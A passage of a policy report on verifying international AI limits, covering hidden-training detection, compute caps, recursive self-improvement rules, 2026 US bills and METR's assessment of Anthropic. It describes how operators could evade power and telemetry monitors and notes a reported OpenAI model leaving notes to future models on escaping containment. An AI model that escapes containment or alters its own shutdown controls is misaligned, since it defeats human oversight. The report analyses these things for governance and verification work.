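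A harder problem than staffing is that the plan fails if a developer can invent a false transcript that ends in the right snapshot. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the re-running test, and Shavit left the problem open. One defence is to make developers register their data and settings before a run starts, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. But this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. Many older chips also lack the security features needed to record snapshots that their owner cannot alter.

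### Telling training from inference

Checking only whether a chip is training at all is easier. Unlike inference, training computes corrections to the model's parameters and applies them, and these extra steps leave a pattern in the chip's power use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Across nine chip models, it was 98.2 per cent accurate and misclassified 3 per cent of permitted work as training. They then tried to evade it over five rounds. Against attackers who had studied an earlier version and devised a new disguise, it detected between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. When training ran on several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6 per cent, because the traffic between chips is hard to disguise. The results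 assume that the readings have not been falsified, but the operator controls the software that reports them.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 unrelated programs. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises they tried. The fourth hides occasional small updates among ordinary inference, and the classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of it, depending on the language model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent, though they designed the rule specifically for that disguise. All four disguises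 slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Both classifiers have to learn what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program only what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator can undermine the program by slipping training into the recordings it learns from. In one test, a minute and a half of training mixed into about half an hour of recordings made the program miss one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

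At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Metering the whole building may be more practical. When many chips train a model together, they all compute at once and then pause to exchange corrections, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator could hide up to 73 per cent of five-minute stretches by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but a day's monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, hiding this way took roughly two to nearly four times as much compute to train a model equally well. A cheat with spare chips might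 accept that, but the extra chips or time needed would make it easier to catch.

These methods suit data centres whose operators have promised to do no training. A cap permits training below the limit, and a large run in progress looks much like a small one, so inspectors enforcing a cap need to know how much computation took place.

Power use is a poor guide to how much computation a machine is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a perfect power meter might miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy each operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator chooses. In the worst case, the missed work could amount to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster, less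 precise format. With all the additional checks they considered, such as repeating the declared work under observation, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent of peak capacity is still enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days, or 10²⁴ in two. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring at declared sites to remain effective as caps fall, because inspectors would watch every chip. This calculation suggests that it won't if inspectors rely mainly on power meters.

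### Six layers, none of them finished

No single method has to carry the whole burden. Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a rule by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the code and data they use | Attackers have often broken such features, and insecure chips may need replacing |
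| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Outside sensors | Meters estimate total work, and a trusted data centre repeats parts of what the operator declared | Needs trusted data centres, and small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations confidentially, for a reward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
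| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence services | States spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors must use the layers to answer the same questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work was within the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared chips. A cheater will exploit whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if a state can hide another one.

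The first layer would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but it is also the hardest to repair, because chipmakers can fix few hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, and the world now has several times as much computing power as those chips provide. Separate devices avoid some of these trade-offs, since manufacturers can build them for security rather than speed and attach some of them to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical and security problems for those too. The last three layers need little new technology. A large training run involves many employees, any of whom might disclose it, although fewer are involved if AI does more of the work.

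Harack and colleagues found that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, such as agreements to pool money or chips for a joint project. Existing hardware would not be enough to verify rules on what data centres compute. That would require monitoring devices and a shared facility, inspected by both sides, where programs could examine secret data without revealing it. Their five-year estimate for such verification already allows for the use of AI in secret military work, but it assumes an effort that no government has yet made.

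Scher and Thiergart say that until the technology is ready, states can often give inspectors access instead. Inspectors could live at the site, count the chips and temporarily read the code. The MIRI draft likewise gives inspectors continuous physical access at first. Many governments would find that harder to accept than a sealed box on a network cable.

### A lower cap fits in a smaller building

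The methods above apply only to sites that inspectors know about. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and software achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A tenth of the chips reach a tenth of the total in the same time:

| Cap | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 29 days | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year |
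|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 79,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 790 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 79 |

As explained in the discussion of hidden chips, satellites can reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore looks just about enforceable against a developer trying to break it quickly. But a developer willing to take a year needs only 790 chips, whose cooling equipment would look normal on a supermarket. Governments relying on satellites would have to set the cap at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be sure of seeing any site that could break it within a year. That is 130 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

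Training slowly is a disadvantage, because a model that takes a year to train uses year-old methods by the time it is finished. But newer chips let a developer who is breaking the rules train faster. The 10-megawatt building full of Rubin chips described earlier could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two months.

A low cap would stop more of the dangerous models if everyone obeyed it, but a high cap is easier to enforce. The MIRI draft tries to address this tradeoff by also controlling small groups of chips. It would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the cap would first have to break the rule on holding chips, and registries and informants might reveal that violation.

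The draft also forbids post-training (further training of an existing model) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. This limit is a weakness, however, because 16 H100s could exceed it in six months while staying in the exempt category.

### What wears a cap down

Even a cap that everyone obeys becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 27 months. A model that required 10,000 chips for a month would then require 1,000, which is roughly the difference between a site that satellites can find and one that they can't. Algorithms may be improving faster now, given how much better Claude has become at speeding up small training programs.

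Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N. If a developer generates ten tokens for each one used to update the model, it uses 20N operations on generation and 6N on learning. A cap that counted only the updates would miss about three-quarters of the compute. A power meter might miss it too, since chips that only generate attempts are doing inference.

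Developers can also improve results without further training, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies of it. A training cap doesn't limit either method. The amount of compute that the MIRI draft forbids for training is enough for a trillion-parameter model to write 500 billion tokens.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, uses less compute than any threshold in the proposals. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the smaller models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in a day and a half.

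Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some larger model already has, so how much it matters depends on the purpose of the cap. Governments can tolerate a good deal of it if they want to stop anyone from building a model more capable than today's. But to keep an existing ability out of most people's hands, they would have to control access to the larger model rather than cap training.

The last problem is that a training run could be split across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, if the links between them were good enough. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to use this method, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site. Lawful developers have little reason to accept the inconvenience of splitting a run, so their practice is weak evidence of what a cheat would do.

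### Falling caps and limits on capacity

The cap could be lowered over time as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's members change the thresholds after it took effect. But lowering the cap makes smaller hidden sites useful to a cheat, so the inspectors' job grows as fast as the algorithms improve. Each reduction also turns more ordinary research into an offence.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no cap can keep a given capability out of reach permanently. They think verification should be used to monitor the most capable systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or computationally expensive experiments on algorithms. The MIRI draft goes further and bans some research on algorithms.

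Another reply is to cap computing capacity as well as the total computation used in training. *A Narrow Path* would set a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* one of 10²⁰. If applied to a single data centre, the first ceiling would allow about 10,000 H100s and the second about 100,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, the smaller site would take eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP that both proposals forbid, and the larger one about ten months. Inspectors could enforce such a ceiling by counting chips, without having to determine whether the chips were used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference.

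A developer could respond by linking several permitted sites, so Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections. A group of, for example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but would have only a narrow link to the outside. A link of 10 megabits per second could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, so the chips could still serve customers. A full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would take more than 18 days to pass through it. Developers can compress corrections and exchange them less often, so regulators might have to make the link even narrower, which would first affect services that send out video. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, though inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had run a second cable.

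Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who were still in doubt could switch the chips off. This works at any cap, provided the chips are in monitored buildings, and an inspector can confirm that the chips are off with a simple power meter. It would also shut down the AI services that hospitals and businesses run on the same machines, so a government would agree to it only if it were very worried.

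## Limits on recursive self-improvement

A limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would restrict how far developers may let AI systems carry out AI research. Unlike a cap on the compute used to build a model, it would regulate who makes the research decisions. A government could enforce it on its own companies by stationing auditors inside them, though the 2026 bills don't make clear what the auditors should look for. Enforcing it on a rival state would be much harder, because a chip runs an experiment the same way whether a person or an AI designed it.

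### Three activities with one name

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

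People now also use the term for much less dramatic things. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, finds that its meanings start with AI that merely makes human researchers more productive. At least three activities go by the name:

- **AI tools speed up researchers.** A person decides what to try, and the model writes the code or summarises the results.
- **AI runs most of the research under human direction.** People set the aims and the budget, while agents choose the experiments, run them and report back.
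- **AI designs its successor without effective human control.** The system decides what to investigate and what to train, and people could not in practice correct it.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion" in a personal post on Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. Ball would support laws against handing control of AI development to AI, but opposes a ban on weak recursion, which has been normal practice in the field for years.

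A regulator would have difficulty with research that AI runs under human direction. It counts as weak recursion while people actually supervise it. If they gradually stop paying attention, it becomes close to strong recursion, even though no one has installed a new system or signed a new document.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), leaves a similar gap. It defines automated AI R&D as any use of AI to accelerate AI research, and fully automated AI R&D as research in which AI systems run the entire process. Every frontier developer already uses AI to accelerate its research, but none is known to have automated the entire process. A legal limit would have to fall somewhere between the two.

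The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) classifies the relevant activities and offers two useful markers: whether a system sets its own research agenda and whether it designs its own successors. No system that a company has disclosed does either, but companies disclose little about their internal research. An auditor could investigate both by asking who wrote the list of research questions and who chose the next model's design.

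In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations are promising to regulate because an auditor can read the access settings that partly determine what an agent may change and who can stop it. But when the institute announced its work on the subject, it acknowledged that there is no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring.

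The limit can also be defined by its effect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety policy, which addresses "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". This definition does not require deciding who is in charge, but someone has to measure the acceleration.

### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that will train the next model, and an engineer approves the change without reading it. In another company, an older model writes the training data for a newer one. In a third, a model designs an AI chip, and later models train on it. Whether these companies are breaking a ban depends on its wording:

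| | Ban on any use of AI to speed up AI research | Ban on AI that trains itself without people | Ban on AI that plans and carries out the development of its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code approved unread** | Breach | Unclear, since a person did approve it | Breach only if people contribute nothing except approvals |
| **Data from an older model** | Breach | Arguably a breach | No breach |
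| **AI-designed chip** | Breach | No breach | No breach |

The hardest case is an engineer who approves an AI-proposed change without reading it, because this produces the same paperwork as a careful review. A law that requires only human approval would permit this, and a law that requires effective human control would need some way to test whether the engineer understood the change.

Training on a model's output is so common that a ban on it would apply to nearly every AI developer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that the major companies routinely use data from their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. A model can also generate many mathematics problems for training and keep those whose answers can be verified. The ban might also cover reinforcement learning, since the model learns from its own attempts.

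A better chip helps to train a better model, which could design a still better chip. But each round of this feedback loop requires manufacturing the new chip, which takes many months and involves engineers at several companies. Legislators who fear a sudden jump in capability could therefore safely leave chip design out of a law on recursive self-improvement and rely on controls on the chips themselves.

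### What the bills would forbid

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its central prohibition, on superintelligence, limits capability, but Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement (RSI). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes RSI as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

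These two phrases would lead to different laws. A company could avoid a ban on development "without human input" by having someone type a sentence of instructions at the start of each project. A ban on the capacity to develop AI would apply to a model that could do research unaided, even if its owner used it only to answer customers' emails. To enforce this second ban, auditors would have to test what models can do rather than watch how researchers use them.

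People who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that means a company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The penalty is about as large as it can be, so deterrence depends on the chance of a conviction. Severe penalties may lower that chance, because prosecutors would have to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

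The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. A regulator could enforce the pause more easily than the ban on recursive self-improvement, because it would not have to determine how much of the work people were doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

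Representative Ro Khanna supports that bill and, on 28 September, announced plans for his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. It would ban RSI and prohibit models from altering their basic goals, or the controls that contain them or shut them down, without a person's involvement. Both bans would last until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency gives its approval. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. Employees who disable safeguards, logging, containment systems or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

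The ban on recursive self-improvement is the least enforceable part of this plan, because the summary doesn't define the term. But if a model alters its own shutdown controls, the change can be shown by comparing the file with an earlier version, provided someone has kept it. An employee who disables a log can be identified, and colleagues could testify about it. The resident auditors would supply evidence that no outsider could get. The agency could also write precise limits into each licence, even if Congress never defined the term.

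On television, Khanna described the target as AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", according to IANS. He added that nobody can build it yet. An early ban would not make any company give up something it already does, but a rule against something nobody has seen is hard to draft. There may not be much time to draft it. Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without people, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*.

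Khanna also wants a verifiable treaty with China that bans RSI and monitors frontier labs. House Speaker Mike Johnson already opposes Khanna's domestic bill and told CNBC he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

### Counting the work that AI does

No instrument measures recursive self-improvement directly, so a practical rule would limit something auditors can count. Sarma and colleagues found that frontier labs do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. A law could require labs to report all three figures, though some would be easier to manipulate than others.

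The share of code that AI writes is the most familiar number. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 per cent was up from the low single digits before February 2025. An auditor with access to the company's code could check the figure if the coding tools label their own changes. But code is only part of research. If writing it takes a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes that part *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

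1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times faster. However fast coding gets, the whole job cannot become more than twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has modelled a similar ceiling on total code output, although some colleagues dispute the assumptions. So a company where AI writes 80 per cent of the code might be doing research slightly faster than before or several times faster.

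A cap on the share of a company's code that AI writes would be easy to evade. Engineers could paste in the model's code under their own names, or the company could buy AI-written software from a subsidiary and count it as a purchase.

Counting tasks is not much better than counting lines of code. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an engineer who used to do ten useful tasks a week might now also have a model draw thirty charts that nobody needs. AI would then be doing 75 per cent of the tasks while barely advancing the research.

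Researchers' own estimates are also weak evidence. In an experiment with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools are much better now, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

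Compute used for AI-directed experiments is a better measure, because experiments run on chips and the software that schedules them can record the size of each job and who submitted it. A regulator might allow a company to use, for example, 20 per cent of its research compute for experiments that AI designed. A researcher could evade this limit by submitting an agent's experiments under a human name, or by approving hundreds of them without reviewing them. Auditors could detect some of this by comparing the agents' logs with the job queue to see where each idea first appeared, and by interviewing the researchers.

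All of these checks require someone inside the company. The power meters and network taps that researchers are developing for compute caps can help distinguish training from inference, but they cannot show whether a person or an AI thought of an experiment. To check that, a rival state would need access to the logs and staff, and therefore to the research itself.

### Signatures and separate systems

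A rule could require a person to approve important steps, such as starting a large training run or changing the training code, instead of limiting how much research AI does. Auditors could easily check that each approval was signed. To judge whether the work was properly reviewed, they could compare the amount of work with the number of reviewers. If agents write 100,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer can check 2,000, the company needs 50 reviewers. If it has five, at least 90 per cent of the code is not properly reviewed, even if all of it is signed off.

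A determined company could hire 50 people to approve code without checking it. Auditors could respond by planting faults in the code and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airport inspectors send dummy weapons through the scanners. This would expose lazy reviewing but would be less useful when code is too complicated for any reviewer to follow, a problem that will grow as the models improve.

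Another approach is to separate the systems that propose, test and approve changes. Banks similarly forbid the employee who requests a payment from authorising it. The rule would bar an agent that proposes a new training method from editing the tests or putting the method into use. Unlike most rules on recursive self-improvement, this one can be checked with a clear result. An auditor can log in with the agent's credentials, attempt both actions and see whether the system blocks them.

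A company could technically comply with this rule by running three copies of one model under different names. The copies might all miss the same fault, or hide one another's mistakes. A stricter rule would require a different model for testing and a person for the final approval.

There are good reasons for such rules even if RSI never happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. Fist and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity test, reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape containment, though the contents of the notes remain unclear. Signatures and separation preserve human control, but they would not slow research much if a company had enough reviewers and computers.

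### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The most serious attempt by outsiders to measure the speed-up directly is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

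METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with the rate before that. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

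The share of the acceleration due to AI is much more of a guess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the rate of progress. Either they overestimated their gains, or something else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, was holding the research back. People still controlled the process and used AI largely as an assistant, which Ball would class as weak recursion, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions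 would soon play a larger part.

Inside access made a large difference to the result, because METR's data included models that Anthropic had trained between July and October and not released. In August, Fist and colleagues noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. A regulator that tested only released products would therefore have had little reason to act.

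Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public cannot judge whether they justify each redaction.

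According to Hyperdimensional, sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind also complained of a lack of rigour, partly because of the redactions, or thought that spending on compute seemed to be driving the gains. Ball adds that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. The agents that write code and design experiments run on inference compute, which all the leading labs have expanded enormously. That is true, but if a company buys chips to run more automated researchers and progress speeds up, AI is still doing the additional work.

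Salvaggio questions METR's independence, calling the assessment "commissioned" and pointing to the organisation's close ties to the industry. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations. A more serious limitation is that METR took part by invitation and cannot compel a company to grant access or provide accurate data.

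A government could give that power to its own auditors, who could read everything without publishing it. This would take few people. Teams of METR's size at a dozen developers would total about 30, though auditors who distrusted their hosts would need more. The redactions suggest that verification between rival states would be much harder. Anthropic would not publish the evidence because it might help competitors, and Chinese inspectors would need that same evidence to verify an RSI limit, so Coe and Vaynman's problem, that inspection can reveal too much, is about as severe here as it can be.

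### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company has treated as a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

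METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It also found that the public report understated the overall acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed, according to thezvi.

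According to Hyperdimensional, a few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended securities filing that it might "imminently" meet its definition. When the findings came out, McCandlish said the company planned to report within weeks on where it stood against the policy.

Anthropic thus both wrote the threshold and judges whether it has been met. It deserves some credit for letting METR see the private figures and for warning investors shortly before selling them shares. But a company that wanted to stay below two could easily have defended an estimate of 1.9. If the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, METR's central figures give about 1.8.

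A law with the same threshold would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. METR's estimate of 1.9 came with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose future estimates are uncertain in the same proportion. If the government must show that the whole interval is above two, it cannot act until the central estimate reaches about 2.5. If the company must show that the whole interval is below two, the limit takes effect at about 1.4. Putting the burden on the company would also give it a reason to produce better measurements instead of hiding them.

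### Could a compute cap do the same job?

One argument is that governments don't need a separate limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because a limit on compute would be enough. Automated AI researchers are programs that need chips to run, and testing their ideas takes more chips. If compute limits how fast AI can improve AI, inspectors could count chips without having to define RSI. Ball's account of weak recursion lends this some support, since he sees it as bounded by the capital developers can raise. Fist and colleagues also mention compute bottlenecks as a reason full automation might only continue the current trend.

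The argument is weak for the research agents themselves, which need little compute. A trillion-parameter model performs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10¹⁴ operations per second, so an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could run four agents, and 10,000 agents would need 2,500 H100s. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than this, so the real number might be several times higher. Even then, a company with a million H100-equivalents would need only around one per cent of them. A cap low enough to rule out 10,000 agents would also shut down most of the company's services to customers.

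Experiments need far more compute, so a cap would have some effect on them, but AI could still make better use of the compute that is left. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 large experiments a month. If its staff have 150 ideas, it will try most of them, including many poor ones. If agents produce 1,000 ideas and are good at ranking them, the same 100 experiments will yield more. The resulting improvements in algorithms would also make the cap lose its effect faster.

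METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so a rule that only held that growth steady would not have prevented the speedup. METR also found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Naam is more sceptical about runaway self-improvement and estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If that is right, growth in compute will remain a major driver of progress, and a cap on it would be quite effective. Who is right depends on how far good ideas can replace large experiments, which nobody has measured well.

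Even on Naam's assumptions, a cap would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement but would not keep people in charge, because a developer could stay well below it while handing the entire research process to AI. A cap may still be the more useful limit for an agreement between the United States and China, since inspectors can count chips without learning what the researchers have discovered.

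### IFP's "if-then" pacing

Fist and colleagues object that "pacing", the word in the July letter from employees of AI companies, could mean almost anything. They propose a conditional version:

1. The government specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and sets a threshold for them after careful analysis.
2. If a company exceeds the threshold, it gets incentives to move compute and staff from that research to one of two other purposes. It can spread existing AI more widely, through inference and new applications. Or it can make further automation safer, by improving the models' safety or society's ability to withstand harm.

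Under this plan, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. Fist and colleagues want to avoid daily jumps like the one with Mythos, which greatly increased what AI could do in cybersecurity. A company would lose nothing before it reached the threshold, so people who doubt that RSI is near should find the plan easier to accept.

The plan leaves the thresholds for later, so it has all the problems of measuring RSI. Someone would also have to check that the company really moved its resources. Serving customers and running research agents are both inference, and a power meter would show little difference between them. Auditors could compare chip-hours with customers' bills, since customers aren't billed for the company's own research agents. Safety research is harder to check. As Ball points out, work on understanding and aligning models can also make them more capable,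 so a company could relabel capabilities research as safety research and continue it.

A trigger that depended on studies like METR's would respond late. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment and published it a week later. At twice the old pace, eleven weeks brings about as much progress as five months did before. The measuring would therefore have to be continuous, with auditors on site.

Fist and colleagues would start with preparations. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The centre would write guidelines for managing rapid improvement and help lead a consortium that builds a fully verifiable data centre. American officials would also use the existing dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare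 for verification. The disclosure law and the budget could come first, since neither requires deciding where the threshold should be.

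## Bans on particular kinds of AI research

A research ban forbids work on a subject, such as more efficient ways to train a model, whether people or AI systems do it. A regulator would therefore avoid the main difficulty with limits on recursive self-improvement, which is deciding how much control people still have over the research. But much of the forbidden work takes only a few people and a few chips, so a ban would probably restrain large domestic companies far better than secret foreign projects.

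### What a ban would cover

The MIRI draft treaty contains the most detailed version. In it, Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop it;
- methods for training outside monitored sites or for evading the treaty's compute thresholds;
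- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

An earlier wording, in *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered any improvement in the efficiency of developing frontier models. The newer wording is narrower but harder to apply, because "significantly" and "dramatically" describe results, which a researcher seldom knows before running the experiment. A lab could ask the international body for a ruling in advance, but a prosecutor would have trouble convicting someone whose modest idea turned out to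 work very well.

### Why a compute cap may need a research ban

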